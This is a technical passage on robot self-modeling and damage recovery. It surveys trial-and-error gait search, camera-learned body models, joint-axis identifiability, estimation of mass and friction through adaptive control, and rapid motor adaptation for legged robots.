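Intelligent Trial and Error assumes the robot is reset before each trial, but a robot alone in a damaged building ends every trial somewhere new, perhaps facing a wall. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) replaced the single speed score with a prediction of where each action will take the robot. After each action, Gaussian processes correct these predictions, and a planner chooses the next action by simulating many possible sequences,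 allowing for the uncertainty in the predictions.

This brings the method closer to an ordinary forward model. A real, damaged six-legged robot used the method to reach a series of targets without human help and recovered most of its ability to walk. The planner has to know where the obstacles are, and the method assumes that actions that don't use the broken parts have much the same results as before the damage.

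A robot can also build its repertoire without a simulator. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot build one from five hours of walking. Their system, URSA, uses the learned world model of DayDreamer, an earlier system that trains a robot on predicted experience, but learns many gaits instead of one. After damage, the robot uses Intelligent Trial and Error to search among 512 of these gaits in eight trials. The prior is the robot's own estimate of how well each gait would work without damage.

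On the real robot, URSA did better than DayDreamer in every damage case except a failed back-right leg. It beat both DayDreamer and a third system, DOMiNiC, in three of the five cases. Two runs per system is thin evidence, but the results fit the finding that most of the recovery comes from having a varied repertoire. In simulation, however, DOMiNiC coped better than URSA when whole legs failed, although it learns only eight gaits, all of which must be nearly as good as the best. Grillotti and colleagues say that a single network produces all of URSA's gaits, so some of them resemble one another and rely on the same legs.

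Short trials can also mislead, because a gait that works for a few seconds may deteriorate when the robot keeps using it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addressed this problem in simulation. Before the test, six-legged robots with various kinds of damage ran gaits for twelve stretches of 0.75 seconds and then a final three seconds. Gaussian processes learned from these runs to predict how well each gait would hold up. After new damage, the robot picks from 24 gaits. Kim's method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so the robot avoids gaits whose performance is uncertain, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus for uncertainty.

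Over 108 test tasks with lost legs, broken lower legs and locked joints, the final gaits scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than those from a search modeled on Intelligent Trial and Error. The share of near-useless gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower. It is less clear that predicting long-run behavior produced the gain. Ranking gaits by their early quality instead lowered the final score by 0.041, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the uncertainty penalty lowered it by 0.068, which is less likely to be chance.

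Kim's predictor also receives information about the damage, including which leg it affects, while the rival search does not. In 50 of the 72 tasks with a lost or broken leg, the robot stopped after its first trial, so much of the result depended on that first choice. Some of the predictor's advantage may therefore come from being given a diagnosis.

Another approach needs no trial phase. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to keep a 68 kg four-legged robot walking when motors lose power. During training, part of the system has access to information that the robot's sensors don't provide, and the policy learns to reconstruct a compressed version of that information from proprioception. The policy can then change the timing of the robot's steps as it walks, without a predefined strategy for each faulty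 leg. The team tested it on uneven ground in simulation and on a flat floor with the real robot.

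## Robots that learn the shape and motion of their bodies from cameras

The program for a robot arm in a crowded workspace has to predict where every part of the arm will be, because the elbow may hit a shelf while the hand is still on the way to a target. A walking robot on open ground can do without a model of its damaged body, and Intelligent Trial and Error finds a new gait without one. Earlier self-models covered much less than the whole body. The starfish robot's program matched its candidate bodies to tilt readings, and the network in the Columbia arm of 2019 predicted the position of the hand. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021; published in *Science Robotics* in 2022), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a network that covers the whole body.

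### The distance from any point to the body

The network takes a point in space and the angles of the arm's four joints. Its output is the distance from that point to the surface of the arm when the joints are at those angles:

distance = F(C(point), K(joint angles))

C, K and F are smaller networks. C processes the point's coordinates, K processes the joint angles, and F combines the two results. The distance is zero on the arm's surface, positive outside and negative inside, so engineers call the function a signed distance function.

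For the one-joint arm, geometry gives the distance directly. If the arm is a thin rod 0.5 m long, a point 0.3 m to the right of the pivot and 0.2 m above it is 0.2 m from the rod when the rod is horizontal and 0.3 m from it when the rod points straight up. At about 34 degrees above horizontal, the rod passes through the point, and the distance is zero. A real arm has irregular parts and several joints, so the team had the network learn the function from data.

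To collect the data, the team put a small commercial arm among five calibrated depth cameras, four around it and one above. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible point. The arm moved to random angles, and software merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The team recorded 7,888 poses at about 8 seconds each, or about 17.5 hours of this random movement, called motor babbling.

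The clouds contain points on the surface but no distances. The training procedure therefore penalizes the network whenever its output breaks one of three rules that a distance function obeys:

- At every point the cameras recorded, the output is zero and rises fastest in the direction that leads straight out of the surface.
- The output changes by 1 cm for every centimeter of movement directly toward or away from the body.
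- Away from the surface, the output is not close to zero.

Training took about a day on one graphics processor. The trained network takes only joint angles as input. For angles outside its training data, it reproduced the arm's shape with an error of about 1% of the workspace. Lipson, quoted in Neuroscience News's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself*, described the predicted body as a "gently flickering cloud" that followed the moving arm.

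### Planning by gradient descent

A program can calculate exactly how the network's output changes when any joint angle changes slightly, and use this to search for joint angles that achieve a goal. Suppose the rod must touch the point at (0.3, 0.2). When the rod is horizontal, it is 0.2 m from the point, and the distance shrinks as the angle increases. At 10 degrees it is about 0.145 m. The program keeps increasing the angle until the distance reaches zero at about 34 degrees. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network, except that the network stays fixed and the joint angles change.

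The search can get stuck. If the rod starts out pointing left, the part nearest to the point is the pivot, which never moves. The slope is then zero, so the program can't compute which way to turn the rod. Chen and colleagues deal with this by starting from thousands of sets of joint angles at once. To make the arm touch a 4 cm ball with any part of its body, the program minimizes the sum of the network's outputs at points on the ball's surface. Finding a solution took about 3 seconds.

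Touching the ball with the hand is harder because the distance function doesn't mark which part of the body is the hand. The team kept the trained network K, added two small layers, and trained only those layers to predict the hand's position. The error on new poses was about 0.5 cm. An identical network that had not first learned the whole body's shape had an error of 1.3 cm, and planning with it was nearly ten times less accurate.

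In the third task, the hand had to reach the ball without any part of the arm hitting a 20 cm block. Gradient descent found the final pose, and a standard planning algorithm, RRT*, found the path to it. RRT* grew a tree of poses from the starting pose, keeping only those that the self-model predicted would not touch the block. In 100 simulated tasks, the planner found 95 paths that were predicted to be free of collision, and 92 of them were, for an overall success rate of 92%. The team also demonstrated all three tasks on the real arm.

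### A dead motor or a changed body

The same network can help diagnose a fault. The program compares the predicted body with a new scan, and a large mismatch shows that something has changed. The program then searches at random for the joint angles at which the predicted body best matches the scan, and compares those angles with the ones it commanded.

A scan of the whole rod shows its length and direction separately, so it can be used to distinguish a shorter arm from a wrong angle, which the one-joint arm's program could not do. A 0.3 m rod looks shorter than a 0.5 m one at any angle.

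Chen and colleagues tested this on the real arm with two changes. In one, they unplugged the data cable of the second-to-last motor, which left its joint at 90 degrees. The program inferred about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, which identified the motor as dead. In the other, they attached a plastic stick to the hand. The inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the mismatch to a change in the body.

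It takes at least two commands to tell a stuck joint from a joint with a constant offset, although the team says that a single scan is enough for the diagnosis. One scan shows only that a joint is not where the program sent it. The diagnosis also assumes that only one of the two changes has happened. It has no category for the slipped angle sensor of the one-joint arm, whose inferred angle would move with the command but always be off by the same amount.

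After either change, about 50 new scans and roughly 8 minutes of further training were enough to update the self-model. Collecting the scans took under 7 minutes, compared with more than 17 hours for the original model. As with the soft wrist, adaptation is quick because most of the learning has already happened.

### One ordinary camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) modeled a robot arm with one ordinary color camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras. The article came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025, when Columbia Engineering called the ability "Kinematic Self-Awareness", though here that means predicting which points in space an arm will fill.

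An ordinary camera doesn't measure depth, so the network has to learn a three-dimensional body from flat images. The method borrows from neural radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing a scene from photographs:

1. The arm moves to random joint angles and the camera takes a picture. A color filter turns the picture into a silhouette, with the arm in white on black.
2. For each pixel, the program draws a line from the camera through that pixel into the scene and picks points along the line.
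3. For each point, the network takes the coordinates and joint angles and outputs two numbers. Density is the degree to which the arm fills the point, and visibility is whether the camera has a clear view of it.
4. The program multiplies density by visibility at each point and adds up the products along the line. The sum is the predicted brightness of the pixel.
5. The program compares the predicted silhouette with the real one and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference.

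A silhouette alone is ambiguous, because a thin rod close to the camera and a thick rod farther away can have the same outline. To get views from more angles, Hu and colleagues used the fact that turning an arm's base by 30 degrees in front of a fixed camera gives the same view as moving the camera 30 degrees around a fixed arm. Their software uses the first two joint angles to convert every picture into a view from a moving camera, so one real camera can replace many. The designers therefore had to tell the software how the first two joints move the arm, so the paper's description of the method as free of prior knowledge about the arm's geometry is too strong. The lines in step 2 also depend on where the camera is.

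The team modeled two arms with four joints each, using 12,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels and keeping 2,000 of them only for testing. They changed the color filter to pick out only the hand's blue pixels and trained further to get a separate model of the hand. A real arm then traced a spiral and moved around obstacles whose positions the program already had. When the team replaced one link with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's. Further training on new pictures corrected the model.

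### Cluttered backgrounds

The color filter only works if the robot's color stands out from everything else in the picture. To test how much this matters, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, built a copy of the four-joint arm with black links and a white base, and put it in front of backgrounds such as leaves, pigeons and a laboratory. They scored each silhouette by its overlap with the correct one, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect silhouette scores 1.

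The color filter scored between 0.15 and 0.25, and a neural network trained to recognize the robot scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The network's silhouettes were much better but still clearly imperfect, and the network needs correct silhouettes to learn from. The comparison covers only the silhouettes, not the accuracy of a body model trained on them.

Rezvani and colleagues found that the body model's error rose three- to fivefold when they added blur or random noise to the pictures. Looking up the most similar pose in the training data gave a lower error, 0.010. Filtering the pictures brought the model's error back down to about 0.006, but each kind of noise needed its own filter, and the researchers knew which noise they had added.

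A mask of the robot's pixels defines in advance what counts as the robot. If a second, identical arm were in view, a color filter would mark both arms, and working out which one belongs to the robot is a separate problem.

### A camera on the robot

*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) uses a camera mounted on the robot itself, which has legs and 12 joints. A network takes five video frames and a motor command and predicts how the body's position and orientation will change. This is a forward model of motion, much like the network that predicted the paths of the RoboCup robots. It doesn't represent the shape of the legs, so it couldn't be used to check whether a knee will hit a step.

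The paper, published in *npj Robotics* in 2025, says the method needs no prior knowledge of the robot's body. This is true of the network's inputs, which are only images and commands, but the designers' knowledge entered through the training data, because the team trained the network on a simulated robot with masses and a body shape they had measured.

### How each point moves per command

The methods for arms all use joint angles as input. A soft hand with air-driven fingers has no joints in the usual sense, and often no sensors, so a group at MIT used an image instead of joint angles. They first called their method Neural Jacobian Fields, in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*. They renamed it the visuomotor Jacobian field in the *Nature* version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Controlling diverse robots by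 inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes that relates small changes in commands to small movements. For the one-joint arm it has a single entry, the slope of x = L cos(angle), which is −L sin(angle). With a 0.5 m arm at 60 degrees, one extra degree moves the tip about 7.6 mm to the left. A point halfway along the arm moves half as far. Each point on the body has its own Jacobian, and the network learns all of them:

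dx = J(x, image) du

Here du is a small change in the motor commands, x is a point in space, and dx is the movement of that point. For the soft hand, which has 15 air channels, J is a table of 45 numbers, one for each combination of channel and direction of movement. The formula is linear, so doubling a small command change doubles the predicted movement. According to Li and colleagues, this built-in linearity is one reason the method works much better on new poses and commands than a network that predicts the movements directly.

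Training needs twelve calibrated depth cameras and 2 to 3 hours of random commands. After each command, the robot settles and the cameras take pictures. The program then changes the command randomly, and the cameras take pictures again. Separate software measures how far each pixel moved between the two pictures. The network gets the first picture from one camera and uses the formula to predict the pixel movements that a different camera should record. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and measured movements. The training data doesn't label which motor moves which finger, but the network learns this because only one explanation fits all the views. When the team removed the comparison between cameras and supplied depth directly, the network mixed up the effects of different motors.

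After training, the program needs only one ordinary camera to control the robot. An operator demonstrates a movement on video, and the program looks for the command change that it predicts will bring the robot closest to the next step of the demonstration. It repeats this about 12 times a second with a new picture each time, so small errors in J don't build up.

The team tested the method on four robots:

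- A soft hand, 3D-printed for about $300 and without internal sensors, picked up a tool from a glass and pushed an apple with it. The hand was on a conventional robot arm.
- A rigid hand with 16 joints opened and closed its fingers with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. The hand's own joint sensors served only to check the result.
- A soft wrist made of tubes that lengthen when twisted reached its goal to within about 7 mm, even with 350 g of weights tilting it. The network had not trained with the weights.
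- A $270 arm with loose gears drew a square and the letters MIT in the air, with an average error below 6 mm.

The result with the weights shows how feedback makes up for an inaccurate model. The weights changed how the wrist responded to its motors, but the program corrected for this without updating J, because the camera showed the remaining distance to the goal at every step.

Using a picture in place of joint angles has a drawback. The distance function of Chen and colleagues accepts any joint angles, so a planner can use it to check a pose the arm has never been in. J describes only the pose in the current picture and is accurate only for small changes from it. The method also assumes that the robot moves slowly enough that momentum doesn't carry it past its target. Li and colleagues note that an outside camera may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, and the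 effect of a leg motor depends on that contact. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* adds that each new robot needs its own training.

### A model with explicit joints

Most of these models store the robot's geometry in network weights, where nobody can read off the position of a joint. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) represents the joints explicitly. It models the robot's appearance as thousands of small colored blobs in space, each belonging to one rigid link, and each turning joint as an axis, a line around which everything farther along the arm rotates. To predict a pose, the program rotates each blob around every axis between it and the base, in order. The same calculation gives the hand's position.

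The program learns which blobs belong to which link from pictures taken while only one joint moves. Chen and Tan find the joint axes from measurements of the hand's position and orientation. When one joint turns and the others stay still, the hand moves along a circle. The circle's center lies on the joint's axis, which is perpendicular to the plane of the circle. The marker's exact position on the hand doesn't matter, because its offset cancels out when the program compares two measurements.

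The designers supplied some of the information in every one of these systems:

| Self-model | Cameras for training | Other information supplied | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five calibrated depth cameras | Joint angles; a boundary that cuts off the background | Distance from any point to the body |
| Hu and colleagues | One color camera | Joint angles; silhouettes from a color filter; how the first two joints move the arm | Whether the body fills a point |
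| Hu, Chen and Lipson | One camera on the robot | A simulated body with measured masses and shape | How the whole body will move |
| Li and colleagues | Twelve calibrated depth cameras | A safe range for each motor; software that tracks pixels | How each point moves per command |
| Chen and Tan | Calibrated color cameras | Joint angles; which joint connects to which; silhouettes; measured hand positions | Appearance and hand position |

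### Good pictures from a wrong body

Explicit axes let Chen and Tan test whether a model that produces accurate pictures also models the body accurately. They made two models of a simulated seven-joint arm with the same blobs, link labels and cameras but different axes. One model used the axes that made its pictures best match the training pictures, and the other used the axes from the hand measurements.

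Chen and Tan scored the pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the average squared pixel error, so a higher score means a better match. On a white background, the model with image-fitted axes scored about 0.55 decibels lower than the other model, a difference of roughly 13% in squared error. It misplaced the hand by 34.19 mm on average, compared with 2.49 mm for the other model, a 13.7-fold difference. When they changed the background to black, the model with image-fitted axes scored 0.19 decibels higher, although the arm and the predicted hand positions were the same.

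The joint axes fitted from images were off by about half a degree in direction and 7.5 mm in position. An error of half a degree at one joint shifts a hand 80 cm from that joint by about 7 mm, and the errors of seven joints can add up. The same errors shift the arm's outline in an image only slightly.

The problem wasn't visible in the model's residual either. To reach a target, a program searches for joint angles that the model predicts will place the hand there, and the residual is the remaining distance between the predicted hand position and the target. It was about 0.03 mm for both models, but when the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.28 mm with one model and 7.64 mm with the other.

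The same thing happens with the one-joint arm when its program keeps using the old length after the accident. The model puts the tip exactly on the target, so the residual is zero, but the real tip stops 10 cm short. The residual measures only how well the program solved the model's equations, not whether those equations describe the arm.

A simulated four-legged robot gave a more extreme result. The model with image-fitted axes had the smaller residual, but its feet were off by about 79 mm while walking, compared with 8 mm for the other model. It covered 152 mm instead of 250 mm and tilted ten times as far. For three of the robot's 12 joints, the wrong axes matched the pictures better than the true ones, so fitting such pictures more closely would make the model of those joints worse.

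One cause is symmetry. The seven-joint arm has a nearly cylindrical link, and the picture hardly changes when that link spins about its center line. This lack of identifiability also affects robots that try to estimate their own weight and friction. Chen and Tan had to supply a separate mask for the link so that the program would label the link's blobs correctly.

The comparison covers only models with explicit axes, so it is unknown whether the other systems have the same gap. But the possibility affects how much weight their reported accuracy deserves. Li and colleagues checked their robots with joint sensors and motion capture, and Chen, Kwiatkowski and their co-workers compared predicted bodies with depth scans, so both groups had a reference outside the color images. Hu, Lin and Lipson scored their models of real arms by the error in the silhouettes, because they had no other equipment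 to measure the arm's shape. The real arm's spiral and its path around obstacles are better evidence than the silhouette scores that the model was usable.

A robot can still complete some tasks when its model has the wrong axes. Both of Chen and Tan's models succeeded in all 50 trials of picking up a ball and putting it down, which allowed an error of up to 40 mm. One model placed the ball about 19 mm from its target and the other about 3 mm.

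### A few measurements from outside

The remedy is cheap in the sense that it takes few measurements. Chen and Tan worked out the minimum for fitting all seven axes of the simulated arm together. Each axis has four unknowns, two for its direction and two for its location. The position of the marker on the hand adds six, and so does the relation between the robot's coordinates and the measuring system's. Six drop out because the choice of coordinates inside the model is arbitrary:

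7 × 4 + 6 + 6 − 6 = 34 unknowns

One measurement of the hand's position and orientation gives six numbers, so at least six measurements are necessary. In the simulation without measurement noise, four measurements gave unstable results and eight brought the error below a millimeter. With 16 measurements that were each off by about 1 mm and a quarter of a degree, the error was 2.75 mm.

The evidence from a real robot is more mixed. An external camera tracked a marker on the hand of a six-joint industrial arm. The self-model predicted the marker's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the manufacturer's model after calibration, and was closer in 13 of 15 poses. But when the arm had to reach targets, the manufacturer's model did slightly better on the 12 that both could attempt, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm. The targets required joint movements of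 no more than 20 degrees from zero, so the test provides little evidence about larger movements.

Chen and Tan then let the program correct the arm's position using the marker, as the MIT group's program did with its camera. The median error fell from 6.2 to 4.3 mm, and 12 of 14 attempts improved.

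## Robots that estimate their own weight and friction while moving

A camera can show where an arm is but not how heavy it is. To move the arm along a path, or just to hold it still, the control program also needs the masses of the arm's parts and the friction in its joints. These determine how much torque (turning force) each motor has to supply, and they can change suddenly, for example when the robot picks up a box. *Estimation of Inertial Parameters of Rigid Body Links of Manipulators* (An, Atkeson and Hollerbach, 1986) notes that even manufacturers typically don't have accurate values, and proposes estimating them from the arm's own movements. Unlike the starfish robot, such an arm starts with a correct description of its structure and learns only the physical parameters.

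### Why torque is linear in mass

Suppose the one-joint arm is a very light rod with a load of mass m at distance l from the pivot. The motor must supply

torque = m l² × angular acceleration + m l × g cos(angle)

where g is 9.8 m/s². The first term speeds the load up and the second holds it against gravity. In each term, one factor depends only on the load and the other only on the motion, so the equation has the form

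torque = Y(motion) × a

with Y = [angular acceleration, g cos(angle)] and a = [m l², m l]. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

For any robot made of rigid links, the torque is linear in a, so doubling every entry of a doubles the torque. This is because the force that moves or supports a particle is proportional to the particle's mass, and the torque at a joint is the sum of the contributions from all the particles beyond it. For a full robot, Y is a large table calculated from joint angles, speeds and accelerations, and a has ten numbers per link. One is the mass, three give the position of the center of mass (each multiplied by the mass), and six describe how the mass is spread out. Friction proportional to speed adds only one more column to Y and one more number to a.

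*Robot Model Identification and Learning* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) explains that linearity lets engineers estimate *a* by least squares, the same calculation used to estimate the one-joint arm's length.

### A weight held level

A 2 kg load held level at 0.5 m needs a torque of m g l = 2 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 9.8 N m, and so does a 1 kg load at 1 m. A robot holding this posture can't distinguish the two loads, however much data it collects. Holding the arm still at a tilt doesn't help, because both torques shrink by the same factor, cos(angle).

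Now the motor accelerates the arm upward from level at 4 radians per second squared. Since m l² is 0.5 kg m² for the first load and 1 kg m² for the second, the extra torques are 2 and 4 N m, which bring the totals to 11.8 and 13.8 N m. If the program measures 9.8 N m with the arm held level and 11.8 N m as it accelerates, it can work out that m l is 1 kg m and m l² is 0.5 kg m², so l is 0.5 m and m is 2 kg.

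The last step works only if the load is concentrated at a point. A uniform 2.5 kg rod about 0.69 m long, with its center 0.4 m from the pivot, has the same m l and the same moment of inertia as the 2 kg point load. Both loads therefore require the same torque in every movement, so the arm cannot distinguish them and does not need to.

Real arms have many parameters like this. An and colleagues put a three-link arm at MIT through three movements of 1.3 seconds each and fitted 30 parameters to 600 samples of torque and motion. The data could determine only 15 independent quantities. The fit gave the third link a mass of 1.89 kg, while the design software gave 19.67 kg. In this arm, that mass affects the torques only in combination with other parameters, and the fit split the total among them arbitrarily. The fitted parameters still predicted the motor torques better than the design values did,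 though the paper mentions no separate test movements, so the comparison somewhat favors the fitted values.

*A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) describes every undetectable change in a robot's inertial parameters as a transfer of mass and inertia between neighboring links. For example, a small weight on the axis of a hinge could be assigned to the link on either side without changing the measurements. The paper gives an algorithm that uses a robot's structure to list the combinations of parameters that measurements can determine.

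### Following a path with the wrong parameters

An and colleagues recorded the motion first and fitted afterward. An adaptive controller updates its estimates while the arm follows its path. Jean-Jacques Slotine and Weiping Li of MIT published a well-known version in 1987, which Wensing and Slotine (2017), in *Cooperative Adaptive Control for Cloud-Based Robotics*, restate. For the one-joint arm, the program repeats the following steps:

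1. It computes the error e, which is the actual angle minus the target angle, and combines it with its rate of change: s = (rate of change of e) + λe, where λ is a positive constant.
2. It commands torque = Y â − K s. Here â is the current estimate of a, and K is a positive constant. In place of a measured acceleration, Y contains the target acceleration minus λ times the rate of change of e, so the arm needs no acceleration sensor.
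3. It changes each estimate at the rate −P × s × (that parameter's entry in Y), where P is a positive constant.

To see why this works, write ã for the parameter errors, â − a. Putting the commanded torque into the arm's equation of motion gives

m l² × (rate of change of s) = Y ã − K s

Now define a quantity V that combines both kinds of error:

V = ½ m l² s² + (sum of squared entries of ã) / 2P

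Its rate of change is s(Y ã − K s) from the first term and −s Y ã from the second. The parts containing ã cancel, which is the reason for the rule in step 3, and what remains is

rate of change of V = −K s²

V falls whenever s is not zero, but it can't go below zero, so s must approach zero if the target path is smooth and bounded. Once s is zero, the rate of change of e is −λe, so the angle error shrinks exponentially. Johansson (1988), in *Stability Problems of Adaptive Robot Control ad modum Slotine and LI*, objected that the 1987 proof followed only s and left out part of the arm's state. Wensing and Slotine's version covers the position error through the definition of s.

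The estimation error ã need not go to zero. When s reaches zero, the estimates stop changing, whatever their values. The remaining errors only have to cancel in the torque, so that Y ã = 0 for this motion. An arm that holds the 2 kg load level has Y = [0, 9.8], so its estimate of m l must settle at 1, but its estimate of m l² can be wrong by any amount. The arm still holds its position perfectly, and the error in m l² shows up only when the arm next moves quickly.

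In an experiment reported in *Adaptive manipulator control* (Slotine and Li, 1988), a high-speed two-joint arm started without values for its parameters, and its controller estimated them within the first half second of a typical run.

### Motion that is rich enough

The estimates do reach their true values if the motion is persistently exciting. This means that there is some length of time T and some positive number α for which, whatever the parameter errors are,

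average of (Y ã)² over any T seconds ≥ α × (sum of squared entries of ã)

Y ã is the torque error that the wrong parameters would cause, so the condition rules out any wrong estimate that causes no torque error for T seconds. According to *Persistency of excitation for uniform convergence in nonlinear control systems*, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge uniformly under Slotine and Li's controller, meaning that the speed of convergence doesn't depend on when the motion begins.

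Moving the arm is not always enough to identify its load. If the arm hangs down and the motor swings it gently from side to side every 2.24 seconds, a 2 kg load at 0.5 m and a 2 kg load at 0.75 m need almost exactly the same torque at every moment, because the longer arm's greater inertia offsets gravity's stronger pull on it. In a small swing, both the acceleration and the pull of gravity are proportional to the angle from vertical, so the two entries of Y rise and fall together. Adding a second tempo would distinguish the two loads. For nonlinear systems such as robots, no simple test guarantees that a path is varied enough to identify the parameters, so engineers typically use paths that mix many frequencies, as *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) notes.

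Other methods relax the condition. *Composite Adaptive Control for Robot Manipulator Systems* (Dong, Hu and Akella, 2019) describes a controller that also uses stored measurements, so the motion has to be rich only for a limited time. Wensing and Slotine have several robots hold copies of the same load and share one estimate. One robot could hold its load level, which gives m l, while another turns its load around a vertical axis, where gravity has no effect and the torque gives m l². Neither motion alone is rich enough to give both. They tested the method in simple simulations.

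Estimating weight and friction is harder for walking robots, because they must move vigorously to get a good model but need one to do so without falling. Lee and colleagues compare this to the chicken-and-egg problem. Poor data can also lead to physically impossible estimates, such as a negative mass, which newer methods exclude by adding constraints.

*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing movements suited to estimating a robot's parameters. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the method estimated 60 parameters, including 22 friction coefficients and 22 values for the inertia of the motors' rotors. The resulting model predicted recorded movements that were not used in the fit better than the original model did. Two competing methods also improved on the original model, so choosing movements this way can't be the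 whole reason for the improvement. The team did not estimate the body's center of mass and inertia because it used only the robot's own sensors, without external motion capture. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) points out that when a robot isn't bolted down, errors in its estimated position are linked to errors in its parameters.

### Half a second of walking

A robot that steps onto ice has no time for a program of test movements. Rapid Motor Adaptation, by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, moves nearly all of the work into simulation:

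1. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk under varied loads, friction and motor strength. Its policy receives 17 such factors, which the simulator supplies, after an encoder network has compressed them into a code of eight numbers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and encoder together, so the code comes to hold whatever helps the robot walk.
2. A second network learns to predict the code from the last half second of joint readings and commands. This is possible because a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one by an amount that depends on the load and the ground. The network trains on walks guided by its own early, bad predictions, so its data includes stumbles.
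3. On the real robot, the second network updates the code ten times a second, and the policy sets the joint targets 100 times a second.

The 12 kg robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down stairs on a hiking trail and in 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles, although it had not trained on stairs or sinking ground. It needed no further training in the real world, whereas an earlier method that Kumar and colleagues cite needed four to eight minutes of new data for each situation.

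Half a second of motion may not be enough to predict the whole code that represents properties such as weight and friction. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) therefore trains the policy further on the predicted codes, so that it learns to walk despite their errors.

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) stays closer to adaptive control. It also multiplies a term that depends on the motion by a list of coefficients, but it computes that term with a neural network instead of the physics that gives Y. The network learns from 12 minutes of flight data what the air's effects on the drone have in common across different winds. During flight, the program changes only the coefficients. In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did with the best nonlinear and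 adaptive controllers of the time.

### Legged robots and humanoids since 2025

Several newer systems estimate named physical quantities, such as mass, instead of an unlabeled code. In *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration* (2025), a four-legged robot was given different payloads, and its estimate of its own total mass quickly rose by the correct amount. Its errors in height and orientation then varied less between payloads. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) reports that in 2025 Martinez and co-workers identified an unknown payload on a Unitree Go1 in real time and passed the result to a controller that plans with the robot's full dynamics, which improved its posture and foot placement.

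Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use the training method of Rapid Motor Adaptation to estimate named physical quantities. A network reads 0.4 seconds of motion and estimates the mass of the robot's trunk and the range of each joint. Its training data came from 36 simulated bodies with 4,096 walks each. A separate policy, trained with the correct values, uses the estimates to control walking. Accuracy improved with motion histories up to about one second long, but the team chose 0.4 seconds as a compromise. A real Unitree Go2, which weighs 15.7 kg, kept walking with a 5 kg payload and with one leg fully locked, while policies without adaptation failed. The team tested on flat ground at a fixed speed and imitated the joint faults in software.

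*SplitAdapter* (2026) estimates the mass of a load in a humanoid's hands and the probability that the robot is carrying one. In simulation with loads of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 kg, the mass estimate converged toward the true value after lifting and stayed stable while the robot carried the box. *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses an adaptive controller on a 28-joint humanoid with unknown payloads. A planner updates the intended motion 50 times a second, and the adaptive controller recalculates the joint torques 500 times a second.

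### Body, ground or a mixture

Rapid Motor Adaptation encodes 17 factors describing the robot's body and the ground in a code of eight numbers, which doesn't separate the two. Training rewards the code only for leading to good walking. A heavy load and a weak motor can both leave a knee lower than commanded, and if they need the same correction, the code can represent them the same way. Kumar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the code doesn't have to be correct as long as it leads to the right action. Similarly, an adaptive arm can hold a weight level without determining m l².

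Only the policy trained with the code can use it. A person can't read the code to decide whether to lighten the load or replace a motor. The coefficients in Neural-Fly represent the wind, but the equation doesn't prevent them from also reflecting a change in the drone that has a similar effect.

Li and colleagues' network is supposed to describe only the body, because it is trained to predict the mass itself. The team varied ground friction when training the walking policy, but reports varying only the joint ranges and trunk mass in the estimating network's data. On an unusual floor, the estimate can stay correct only if the floor and the load have distinguishable effects on 0.4 seconds of motion. The network also estimates a fixed list of quantities, which includes trunk mass but not the position of a pack that has slid to one side, so the pack's effects would show up as errors in the other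 estimates.

A robot's estimates depend on where its designers draw the boundary of its body. A robot that estimates its total mass counts a payload on its back as part of itself, which is the right choice for balance. *Adaptive-MHE* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere and estimates the properties of objects and the environment while a legged robot handles them. To get through a doorway, a robot needs to know its payload's shape rather than its mass. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation* points out that methods that estimate a payload's mass and inertia don't reveal its shape, so the robot may detect that a load sticks out past its sides only when the load bumps into something.

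## A walking robot whose learned world model includes its body

A robot can also learn a model without anyone deciding in advance which quantities belong to its body. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had a four-legged robot, a Unitree A1 with 12 motors, learn a model that predicted its own sensor readings. The robot learned to walk mainly by practicing in sequences predicted by this model, starting on its back without a simulator or any earlier training.

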